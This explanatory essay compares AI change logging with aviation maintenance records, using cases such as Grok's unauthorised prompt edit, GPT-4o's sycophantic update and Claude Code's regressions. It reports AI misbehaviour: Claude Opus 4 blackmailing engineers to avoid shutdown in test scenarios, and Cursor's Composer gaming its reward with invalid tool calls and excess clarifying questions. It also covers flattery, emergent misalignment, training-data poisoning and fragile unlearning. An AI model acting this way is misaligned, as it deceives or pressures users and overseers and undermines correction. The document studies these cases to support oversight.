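At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone edited the system prompt for the version of xAI's chatbot Grok that replies to users on the social network X. Grok then began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the edit was unauthorised, instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and bypassed the company's existing review process for prompt changes.

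xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a team to monitor replies around the clock. It did not name the person responsible or explain how they had avoided the review. Grok's own replies blamed a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's output is poor evidence of who edited its prompt.

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that an earlier unapproved edit, in February, had briefly made Grok censor sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee then too. That incident gave xAI good reason to make the review impossible to skip, but someone could still skip it three months later.

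Software can enforce a signature better than aviation can. An aircraft's engines will start whether or not a mechanic has signed the log, but a chatbot's serving software could refuse to load any prompt without two valid cryptographic signatures, one from the author and one from a reviewer. The developer would still need a way to make urgent changes overnight. Perhaps one person could be allowed to restore an earlier approved prompt but not write a new one. The developer would also have to limit who can change the serving software, because an administrator who can switch off the check can avoid both signatures.

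### Signing for behaviour that nobody can fully test

A mechanic checks work against approved data, such as the correct tyre pressure. Users can ask a chatbot a practically unlimited number of questions, so nobody can certify how it will answer all of them, and anyone who signs to say "this model behaves safely" is guessing.

But Ortiz didn't certify that the aircraft would be safe on every future flight. The signature covered a tyre change that followed a stated procedure. An AI approver can make a similarly limited statement (the details are again imaginary):

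> I approve system version 212 for release to all users. The team followed release procedure 7. The model left out 10 necessary warnings in 15,000 test questions, and the limit is 15. Nobody tested languages other than English. This approval ends if anyone changes the weights, prompt, settings, tools or filters. M. Okafor, release manager [signature]

Okafor can check each of these statements, and an investigator can later find out whether they were true. The line about languages matters as much as the test score because, without it, readers might assume the approval covers Spanish.

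The reply is only partly convincing. Under § 43.11, an inspector certifies that the whole aircraft is "in airworthy condition", a broader claim than a mechanic makes about one job. Inspectors can make this claim because engineers have already shown, with calculations and tests, that an aircraft matching the approved design is safe within stated limits. No comparable work connects a model's test results to its behaviour in every conversation. OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model may be able to do in real use.

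Even a perfect score proves less than it seems to. Suppose the model recommends no lethal doses in 15,000 test questions. The highest failure rate, p, that would still give such a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 15,000, or 1 in 5,000.

At that rate, a million similar questions a day would lead to 200 lethal recommendations a day. This estimate also assumes that the test questions resemble what users ask. Okafor could honestly sign for the test result, but not for a claim that the model never recommends a lethal dose.

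So the objection rules out a signature that certifies the whole model, but not one that certifies a procedure and its results. The second kind is still worth having if the procedure is demanding and the developer can't weaken it whenever a model fails.

### When AI did the work

AI agents can now do much of the work that a person signs for. According to 卜, OpenAI's guidelines include using agents to find and repair flawed reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model trains. An agent might also write training examples, run the tests and draft the log entry, which could leave the signature as the only human contribution.

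The aviation rule on supervision is hard to satisfy at this speed. Suppose an agent writes 12,000 training examples overnight. At 30 seconds each, a supervisor would need 100 hours to read them. If the supervisor instead reads 300 at random, the chance of seeing at least one bad example is

- 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95% if 1% of the examples are bad
- 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26% if 0.1% are bad

The second case still leaves 12 bad examples, which might matter if they all concern the same drug. An honest supervisor would sign a statement that they had read 300 of the 12,000 examples.

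The airline rules on contractors may be a better model than those on apprentices. An airline can hire another company to do maintenance, but under the rules in the eCFR, the airline remains primarily responsible for the aircraft. Its representative must be available when the contractor needs a decision but doesn't have to watch every mechanic constantly. Similarly, an AI developer could answer for its agents' work without having a person read all of it. An agent has no certificate to lose, so responsibility has to stay with people and companies.

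A second AI system could inspect the first one's work by reading all 12,000 examples. But if both are copies of the same model, they may make the same mistakes, just as a mechanic who services both engines of an aircraft may repeat an error. A different model would be a better inspector, though models trained on similar data can still share errors. The human signer would need to know how often the inspecting model misses faults, which the developer could measure by planting known errors among the examples.

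The signer also needs evidence that the agents did not write. OpenAI's guidelines call for tamper-proof records of what agents do in training, evaluation and internal use. If an agent reports in a draft entry that a test passed, the signer can check this against the record of the test. This check is especially important for a model like Astra, which did worse than its predecessor at reporting its own actions.

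The human signer risks becoming someone to blame. A junior engineer who has ten minutes to approve a week of agents' work can't exercise much judgment, and punishing that engineer after a failure would not make the next release safer. A signature means something only if the signer has time to examine the evidence and the power to refuse. The executive who sets the deadline should also have to sign for allowing so little time.

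## Tracing an effect to its cause when several changes interact

Even when a log has an accurate, signed entry for every change, people may be unable to explain why a system got worse. Developers often release several changes close together or merge them into one update, so users experience them all at once. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a detailed account of such a case, so readers can check how much a log would have helped.

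### The flattering update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation republished by Khaleej Times, describes how OpenAI chose what to release. Engineers made many versions, each trained slightly differently, and tested the few that scored best on intelligence and safety with some users. People preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

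OpenAI overruled the testers' doubts, and accounts differ on whether those doubts included sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that no one had explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing. The Decoder, summarising the Times, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone said HH was too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. A dated note from one of the testers would show which account is right.

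The release notes gave little detail. As The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT gets an update* (2025), OpenAI told users that it had adjusted how the model saves memories, improved its science and mathematics, and tried to make conversations more productive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the model "glazes too much", meaning that it flatters users. OpenAI described the new reward signal a week later.

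The updated GPT‑4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, it gave an "early assessment" that each of the changes may have contributed. It said that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a general effect.

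This is plausible, but OpenAI published no measurements of each change's separate contribution. The ratings signal may have caused nearly all of the flattery, each change may have added a little, or the problem may have arisen only from a combination of changes. The pre-release evaluations can't settle the question because none of them tracked sycophancy, so the changes "looked beneficial" only on the things OpenAI measured. A log would have preserved the list of changes and the testers' doubts, but the field for measured effect on flattery would have been blank for every change.

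### Three entries for Claude Code

In April 2026, Anthropic explained why some people had been getting worse results from its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights. Sonnet and Opus are Claude models, and the effort setting controls how long a model reasons before it answers. As log entries, the changes look like this:

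| Field | Reasoning effort | Reasoning history | Length limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Users reported long waits and an interface that seemed frozen | Anthropic wanted idle sessions to resume faster and more cheaply | Anthropic found its new model, Opus 4.7, too wordy |
| Change | Lowered the default from high to medium | Deleted old reasoning after an hour's idleness, then, because of a bug, on every later turn | Added a prompt line capping text between tool calls at 25 words and most final answers at 100 |
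| Dates | 4 March to 7 April | 26 March to 10 April | 16 to 20 April |
| Models | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |
| Effect | Shorter waits, but users found the tool less intelligent | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool | A 3% drop on one evaluation, for both Opus models |
| Reversal | Restored high effort after users asked for it | Fixed the bug | Removed the line |

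Only the effort change began with user feedback, and Anthropic reversed it after other users gave the opposite feedback. Before reversing it, Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the medium default. The other two changes started inside the company, although user reports helped Anthropic find and fix all three problems. A log restricted to feedback-driven updates would have included only one of the three causes.

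On release day, Anthropic could have recorded the trigger, the intended change and the start date, but not the effects on users. The description of the reasoning-history change would also have been wrong, because an engineer would have written that the software deletes old reasoning once. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and finding and confirming the cause took more than a week once Anthropic was looking for it. For the length limits, the list of affected models could also have been wrong. Anthropic was preparing for Opus 4.7, but the new line also applied to older models. The company has since added instructions to its developers' tools to restrict such changes to the model they target.

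InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* calls the three changes overlapping in its full headline. By Anthropic's dates, only two of them overlapped:

| Period | Days | In force |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 26 March | 22 | Lower effort |
| 26 March to 7 April | 12 | Lower effort and deleted reasoning |
| 7 to 10 April | 3 | Deleted reasoning |
| 10 to 16 April | 6 | None of the three |
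| 16 to 20 April | 4 | Length limits |

A timeline like this is useful mainly for ruling out causes. If a user complained about forgetfulness on 8 April, the effort setting was no longer a possible cause. On 30 March there were two possible causes, but the bug could not have affected a session that had never been idle for an hour. A complaint about 12 April needs another explanation, which may just be bad luck. Anthropic started investigating in early March and at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

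InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo's independent analysis of 6,852 session files found that Claude had begun to edit code sooner and reason less deeply. Either the lower effort or the deleted reasoning could produce that pattern, so the symptoms alone would not have been enough to identify the cause.

InfoQ also reports that a Reddit user found that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic announced their removal. The user quoted the phrase "short and concise", which is different from the line Anthropic removed, so the user and Anthropic may both be right. With a log of the full text of each prompt, readers could check whether they are.

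### Measuring an interaction

Two changes interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects:

joint effect = effect of A alone + effect of B alone + interaction

To find the interaction, a developer needs four scores, namely the original system's, the score with each change alone, and the score with both. If *s* stands for a score,

interaction = s(both) − s(A) − s(B) + s(neither)

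The FeedbackLog for a hypothetical image-recognition system contains real measurements of this kind. Barker and colleagues began with a model that scored 34% on difficult images of vehicles, and their imaginary regulator required more than 50%. No single update was enough. They reached 55% by combining a larger network, ResNet-101, with CutMix, a technique that pastes patches of training images into one another. Single updates scored 47% and 48%. Taking those as the scores for ResNet-101 and CutMix, the separate gains were 13 and 14 points, and the joint gain was 21:

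21 = 13 + 14 + interaction, so the interaction is −6 points.

The exact figure depends on which score belongs to which update. But if one update scored 47%, the interaction is negative whenever the other scored above 42% by itself. The gains overlap, perhaps because both updates corrected some of the same mistakes.

The interaction also makes each change's credit depend on the order in which the team adds them. If the team adds ResNet-101 first, the log shows a gain of 13 points for ResNet-101 and 8 for CutMix. In the opposite order, it shows 14 for CutMix and 7 for ResNet-101. Averaging the two orders gives ResNet-101 10 points and CutMix 11, which add up to the total gain of 21, but the team can't calculate those averages from a log of only one order.

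Even the size of the interaction depends on whether the two gains are added or compounded. ResNet-101 alone removes about 20% of the original errors, and CutMix alone removes about 21%. If each removed the same share of the remaining errors, the pair would reach 58%, so the shortfall is three points instead of six. A log should therefore keep all four scores so that readers can calculate the interaction either way.

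Interactions can be much larger when behaviour depends on which of two answers scores higher. Suppose a model's main reward signal favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 0.20, and two new signals each favour the flattering answer by 0.12 (the numbers are invented). With only one new signal, the honest answer still scores 0.08 higher. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.04 higher. Testing each signal separately would find no flattery, so the whole effect comes from the interaction. Changes that look harmless individually can fail together in this way, though nobody has shown that this happened to GPT-4o.

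One change can also hide the effects of another. While Anthropic was looking for the reasoning bug, an unrelated change to how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. An internal experiment with message queues also made the bug harder to reproduce. A log of public releases would have omitted that experiment, so a developer should also record what is running on its own test systems.

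Anthropic could have estimated the interaction between lower effort and deleted reasoning from the 12 days when both changes were in effect. Some users had presumably set the effort back to high, and some sessions kept their reasoning because they were never idle for an hour, so the data would include all four combinations of high or lower effort with kept or deleted reasoning. The comparison would be rough because people who choose high effort probably have harder tasks.

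### Too many combinations

If a developer can switch each of n changes on or off, there are 2ⁿ possible systems. Three changes give eight systems, ten give 1,024 and 20 give 1,048,576. At an hour per test, one machine would need about 43 days to test every combination of ten changes and about 120 years for 20. If each combination needs its own training run, even eight may be too expensive.

The usual shortcut is ablation, which removes one change at a time to measure what each contributed. For 20 changes this takes 21 tests, including one of the complete system. Anthropic tested the new system prompt line that set the length limits for several weeks and saw no decline. It found the 3% drop only when it ran ablations, removing lines from the prompt, with a broader set of evaluations. The company has promised to run broad evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to continue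 the ablations.

One-at-a-time ablations can badly misjudge changes that interact. Suppose two lines in a prompt each make a chatbot omit medical warnings (again with invented numbers):

| Lines in the prompt | Answers missing a warning |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1% |
| "Be brief" | 8% |
| "Answer only what the user asked" | 8% |
| Both | 9% |

Removing either line from the full prompt lowers the rate by only one point, so each seems to have little effect, yet together they account for eight points. The opposite happens with the two reward signals that favour flattery. Removing either one eliminates the problem, so each seems to be the whole cause.

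Testing pairs of changes would catch both errors. Twenty changes make 190 pairs, and testing them all is feasible for prompt edits but not for most training runs. Engineers would have to pick the pairs most likely to interact, such as two changes that both affect length.

Another shortcut uses the order of release. An engineer restores the version from halfway through the sequence, checks whether the fault is there, and repeats the process on the half that must contain the change that made the fault appear. This narrows 20 changes to one in about five tests, but that change may have been harmless without an earlier one.

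### Aircraft modifications interact too

Hardware has the same problem. The FAA's *Compatibility of Changes to Type Design Installed on Aircraft* (2016) defines compatibility as ensuring that separately approved changes don't create a safety issue when installed together. For example, heat from a searchlight could damage the inflatable floats beside it on a helicopter, and an autopilot may not suit an aircraft after other modifications increase its drag. New devices can also overload a shared generator. Much like the two reward signals, two devices that need 30 amps each are fine separately but together exceed a spare capacity of 50 amps.

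When a design change is approved for many aircraft, the approval states that the installer must determine whether it is compatible with earlier modifications. The owner should give the installer the aircraft's records for this check. If the installer finds a conflict, nobody may approve the aircraft for return to service until it is resolved. When a modification has several optional configurations, the FAA wants each one assessed alongside the other modifications, which increases the number of combinations installers face.

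An AI developer could add a similar line to each log entry, listing the other changes in force and the combinations that staff tested. Interactions would be difficult to find, however. An installer can start by checking equipment that shares power, heat, space or structure, but two updates made by training share the model's weights, and the effects can appear in subjects that seem unrelated to either update.

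### Narrow training, broad effects

In a fairly harmless case, OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the first good clue came months later, with GPT-5.4. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared training answers that contained creature words with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

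OpenAI had applied this signal only under the Nerdy personality, yet the habit spread to answers given without that personality. Goblins also turned up in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. Staff had to add an instruction to the programming tool Codex to discourage mentions of them. A log entry that gave the reward signal's scope as "Nerdy personality only" would have correctly recorded where OpenAI applied it, but not how far its effect spread. The entry for GPT-5.5 would also have needed a link to the origin of its training data, because nobody added a goblin reward to that model.

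In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a more dangerous kind of spread, which they named emergent misalignment. After they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it began to recommend crimes and praise dictators in answers unrelated to programming. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. When Betley's team presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

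That contrast did not hold in Nadaf's own experiments on a smaller model, where the course version produced at least as many misaligned answers as the insecure code. Nadaf also found an interaction between datasets, in which spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects caused more broad misalignment than the sum of the separate effects would predict. This result comes from one model, but it suggests that developers who check their medical and financial data separately may underestimate the combined effect.

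Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the problem. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, using questions outside the subject of the training data. If a behaviour occurred at rate r before training and r′ afterwards, its shift was

(r′ − r) ÷ (1 − r),

so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for the most susceptible model to 0.001 for the least, with no clear relationship to size. The near-zero result may be due to an unusual design that left the training method with less to adjust. The researchers trained each combination only once, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the variation.

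Their most useful finding for a log is that a single safety score can miss changes in behaviour. They also scored every trained model on the eight questions from the original research, and 1,317 pairs of models had identical scores. In 68% of these pairs, the shift in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Training on one set of faulty mathematics gave an average score of zero on those questions, even though deception had shifted by 0.31. A log entry with only that score in its "measured effect" field could have read "no effect".

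The effect of training also depends on the starting model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow training could partly predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. A dataset that did no harm to one checkpoint may therefore harm the next, so the log entry has to identify both the dataset and the checkpoint.

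### From a behaviour back to the training data

An ablation can show that a dataset caused a problem without showing which examples in it were responsible. Training data attribution tries to answer that question by estimating how a behaviour would change if the developer removed an example or gave it more weight. A standard formula for the influence of an example z on a behaviour φ is

influence(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

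∇φ is the direction of weight change that increases the behaviour fastest, and ∇ℓ(z) is the direction that most increases the model's error on example z. Training moves the weights opposite to ∇ℓ(z), which is why there is a minus sign. H describes how sharply the training error curves in each direction and corrects for some weights being easier to move than others. An example therefore scores high if learning from it pushes the model towards the behaviour.

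H is very large for a language model, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes a simpler method, TracIn, which compares the two directions at a series of checkpoints. A developer that wants to use TracIn later has to keep those checkpoints.

The way to test such scores is to remove the suspected examples and train again. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, did this with about 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, which made a model misaligned in roughly 45% of its answers. They repeated each experiment 12 times with different random choices:

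| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The most influential 20% | About 40% |
| The least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

The scores are informative, but removing the worst fifth of the data reduced the problem by only about a ninth. A model trained only on the low-scoring examples still became misaligned. The most influential examples also differed from model to model, so a developer can't simply reuse a list of them from its previous model.

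Older methods also often pick out training examples that merely share words with the answer under investigation. An engineer looking for the source of flattery might get examples about the same topic instead. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, trace a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. Their simplest shortcut took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for the standard method, and often worked about as well. They tested it on models with seven and eight billion parameters.

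Most of this research uses data that someone deliberately made harmful. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) is more relevant to ordinary updates because it studies a fault that arose by accident in OLMo 2, an open model. During training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the model learned to comply with some harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It still refused the same requests without the instruction, so a safety test without such instructions would have missed the fault.

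Goodfire ranked the 378,000 training pairs by how closely they matched the new behaviour. Many of the top pairs had a harmful answer marked as the preferred one. The researchers then tried three remedies and retrained the model after each:

| Remedy | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in the highest-ranked pairs | 78% |
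| Remove all data from four of the 20 models that had generated it | 84% |

Once the ranking tool existed, running it on the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a method based on the influence formula and $500 for having another model judge the data. The success of the last remedy is encouraging for record-keeping, since the researchers could try it only because the dataset recorded which model had produced each answer. That information is easy to log.

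These methods can help a developer find suspicious groups of examples in a dataset it has kept, but they cannot yet show a user how one thumbs-down changed a chatbot. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) still call finding the most influential data for an output "a fundamental open problem" in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. Attribution is harder with reinforcement learning because the model writes its own training answers as it goes. Researchers have begun to extend attribution to that setting, but a developer could trace an effect only if it had saved those answers and their reward scores.

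### Causes that no entry contains

Sometimes no logged change caused the effect. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes two explanations the company considered. Later training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or the behaviour might have come from the initial large-scale training and later training had failed to discourage it. Anthropic now believes the second is largely right. The model's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, and the model had not learned to apply the same standards when it could use tools and act on its own.

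An investigator would find no change log entry that introduced blackmail, because the fault lay partly in something Anthropic hadn't done. The initial training data can also be hard to examine. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) linked emergent misalignment to stories about villains and domination, but the models' developers had not disclosed their data, so the researchers searched a public collection of text as a substitute.

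A log needs to allow "no logged change" as a cause, and it should record each cause as a dated judgment with the evidence beside it. For the GPT-4o update, the entry for 29 April 2025 would list the cause as too much weight on short-term feedback, and the entry for 2 May would list it as several changes in combination. Both entries would list the same evidence, "no separate test for flattery".

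## Continuous updates and what a rollback can undo

Anthropic took weeks to separate the effects of three changes to Claude Code. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, can release more than three versions of its model in a day. Its updates are therefore a good test of whether some model updates are too continuous to log as separate changes.

### A new checkpoint every five hours

Cursor's coding model, Composer, edits a programmer's files and runs commands. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company trains it on the reactions of the people using it:

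1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from these interactions.
2. Software turns the responses into reward signals.
3. Cursor calculates how to adjust all the weights, and updates them.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint, and the cycle starts again.

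One cycle takes about five hours. Cursor keeps cycles short because this kind of training works best when the rated responses come from the model being trained. Training for weeks on reactions to an old checkpoint would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on its users. With real-time training, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not report how many checkpoints these changes took, so the figures don't show what any single update did.

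A five-hour cycle allows at most about 1,750 checkpoints a year, nearly four times the number of screenings for a typical US reactor. A utility with four reactors would do more than 1,750 screenings a year, so the volume of records is manageable. But most changes at a plant affect one piece of equipment or one procedure, whereas every new Composer checkpoint can change all the weights.

Each checkpoint is still a discrete change. It is a file with a hash and a release time, and Cursor can compare it with the previous file. But the feedback in it isn't itemised, because each update combines the reactions of many programmers.

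### Logging the procedure and the batch

Logging each checkpoint separately would produce 1,750 nearly identical entries a year, each recording that Cursor had trained on the latest feedback and the tests had passed. Changes to the training procedure were more informative, and Jackson and colleagues describe two.

Composer has to call tools, for example to read a file. Cursor originally threw away training examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by making an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

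The other fault was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it got no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Cursor wants some clarifying questions, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and Composer began to edit much less often. Staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function.

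A simpler case shows how one number in a reward can shape thousands of checkpoints. Cursor's older Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give an example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

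0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make a suggestion only if the chance is above 25%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, but training on it produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had far fewer bad ones to reject. A log entry for the reward would explain this change. The entries for individual checkpoints, which Cursor was producing every 1.5 to 2 hours, would not.

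Cursor does not propose a format for a log, but its two fixes suggest keeping a full entry, with all ten fields, for each change to the training procedure, and a much shorter one for each batch of checkpoints. A week's batch might look like this (with invented numbers):

> The software released checkpoints 2041 to 2074 from 1 to 7 June under reward version 18, using feedback from all users who allow training. It did not release one other checkpoint, which failed the tests. The share of replies containing an edit fell from 61% at the start to 57% at the end, compared with 66% for reference checkpoint 1900.

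The last line uses a fixed reference version to reveal slow drift. The share fell by about 0.1 percentage points per checkpoint on average, which a test of two neighbouring checkpoints would almost certainly miss. The full entry should also list the hours during which Cursor collected feedback, because a five-hour window in the European morning probably reaches different programmers from one in the Californian afternoon.

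Under this arrangement, a person can sign off on the reward, the tests and the limits, and software can release any checkpoint that passes, much as under the FDA's predetermined change control plans. A customer investigating a strange edit would still need to know which checkpoint made it, so the editor should store the checkpoint number with each edit.

Cursor also still releases named models, such as Composer 2.5, which it built on the same open-source checkpoint as Composer 2. A named release is a natural time for a fuller evaluation and a new reference version. But the company is also exploring models tailored to particular organisations. If it retrained a separate model for each of 100 customers every five hours, it would make about 175,000 checkpoints a year, and each customer would need its own batch log.

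### Memory as an unlogged change

A chatbot that remembers its users can change for one person without a new release. When ChatGPT's memory launched in 2024, it mostly kept details that users had asked it to remember. Since April 2025, a background process has also used past chats to write notes about each user. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a more capable version, from 2026, that revises its notes over time. For example, once a user's planned trip to Singapore is over, it rewrites the note to describe a past trip.

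OpenAI can log the launch of this system as a single change, but the system then keeps rewriting the notes, which affect each user's answers differently. Aviation deals with a similar problem by keeping a record for each aircraft, because two aircraft of the same type soon have different histories.

ChatGPT users get part of such a record. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, they can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, and a list of sources may appear below a personalised answer. But the summary can omit details, the list may not include everything that shaped the answer, and only some plans offer a version history for saved memories. If ChatGPT's advice changes, a user may not be able to tell whether OpenAI changed the model or ChatGPT updated its memory.

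These notes can make a model much more sycophantic. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks. They then asked five models for advice about personal conflicts, with and without the students' data, and measured how often each model avoided telling the user they had done anything wrong. Adding a memory profile increased this avoidance by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1.

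Some models also became more agreeable after artificial conversations unrelated to the user, including Llama 4 Scout, where the increase was 15%. The effect may therefore come partly from the length of the history rather than its content. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tries to separate these causes by giving models invented profiles that either match the user or don't. Whatever the cause, a developer that tests an update only on blank accounts could record "no increase in flattery" and be wrong about most of its regular users.

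ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, confirmed in September 2025 that the system could switch models mid-conversation when the discussion became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had selected (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

A developer could deal with all of this by storing identifiers for the checkpoint and prompt version with each reply, along with a hash of the user's notes. If someone complained that ChatGPT had changed, support staff could check which of these differed between two replies. To recover the old notes, however, the developer would have to keep copies, since a hash doesn't reveal the text, and these would include things the user had asked ChatGPT to forget. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, which is one compromise between debugging and privacy.

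### Restoring an earlier version

Reloading a saved checkpoint restores the old weights exactly, but it takes time on a service with millions of users. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 in stages:

| When | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 to Friday 25 April | Released the update |
| The next two days | Monitored use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as expected |
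| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 April | Began returning everyone to the previous version |
| About 24 hours later | Completed the rollback |

OpenAI spread the rollback over a day to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Some users could have had the flattering version for about five days. During both the release and the rollback, two people asking the same question could have received answers from different models, so a log needs start and end times for each.

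A stopgap needs its own log entry because it also changes the system. If a developer restores the old weights but leaves an emergency instruction against flattery in the prompt, nobody has tested that combination, and it may be needlessly blunt.

A rollback also removes any improvements the update made. If Cursor rolled back a week, it would lose about 34 updates, most of which may have been harmless or useful.

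### Removing one batch of feedback

Suppose a developer discovers that fake accounts submitted thousands of thumbs-up ratings last month, and wants to remove the ratings' influence while keeping everything the model has learned since. The most reliable method is to train again without those ratings, but *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) calls retraining large models from scratch "often prohibitively expensive". Machine unlearning is an attempt to get a similar result by adjusting the trained model.

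The goal is easy to misunderstand. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, separate two aims that researchers often combine. If D is all the training data and S is the set of examples to remove, then

- untraining tries to produce the model that would have resulted from D without S
- unlearning tries to produce the model that would have resulted from D without *any* example of the behaviour that S represents

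Suppose the developer has found only 500 of 2,000 fake ratings. Perfect untraining would remove the influence of those 500 and leave that of the other 1,500. Triantafillou and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which methods designed for untraining failed catastrophically when researchers knew about only some of the corrupted data. A developer investigating bad feedback will often know about only some of it.

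Untraining has a formal definition. Training involves random choices, so retraining twice gives two slightly different models, and the definition has to compare probabilities. For every set R of possible models, it requires

Pr(retrained model is in R) ≤ e^ε × Pr(untrained model is in R) + δ,

and the same with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, e^0.1 ≈ 1.105, so no result can be more than about 10.5% likelier from one process than from the other.

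By this standard, some requests require no change to the weights. If a user withdraws one thumbs-down and a model trained without it would behave the same, the developer could delete the rating from its dataset and record "no change to weights needed", provided it had some evidence that the behavior would be the same.

Ratings are especially hard to remove because they can affect a system in two places. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a developer uses people's ratings to train a reward model, which then scores the main model's answers during training. The method in *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) therefore first reverses the unwanted feedback's influence on the reward model, then fine-tunes the main model. This avoids a complete retraining but only approximates its result.

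So far, approximate unlearning has not been very durable. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* cites a 2024 evaluation in which a small amount of further training brought back more than 88% of what leading methods had supposedly removed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes research that attacked models after they had unlearned hazardous knowledge. The research found that the unlearning methods mainly hid the knowledge and were about as easy to defeat as ordinary safety training. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also calls current techniques fragile.

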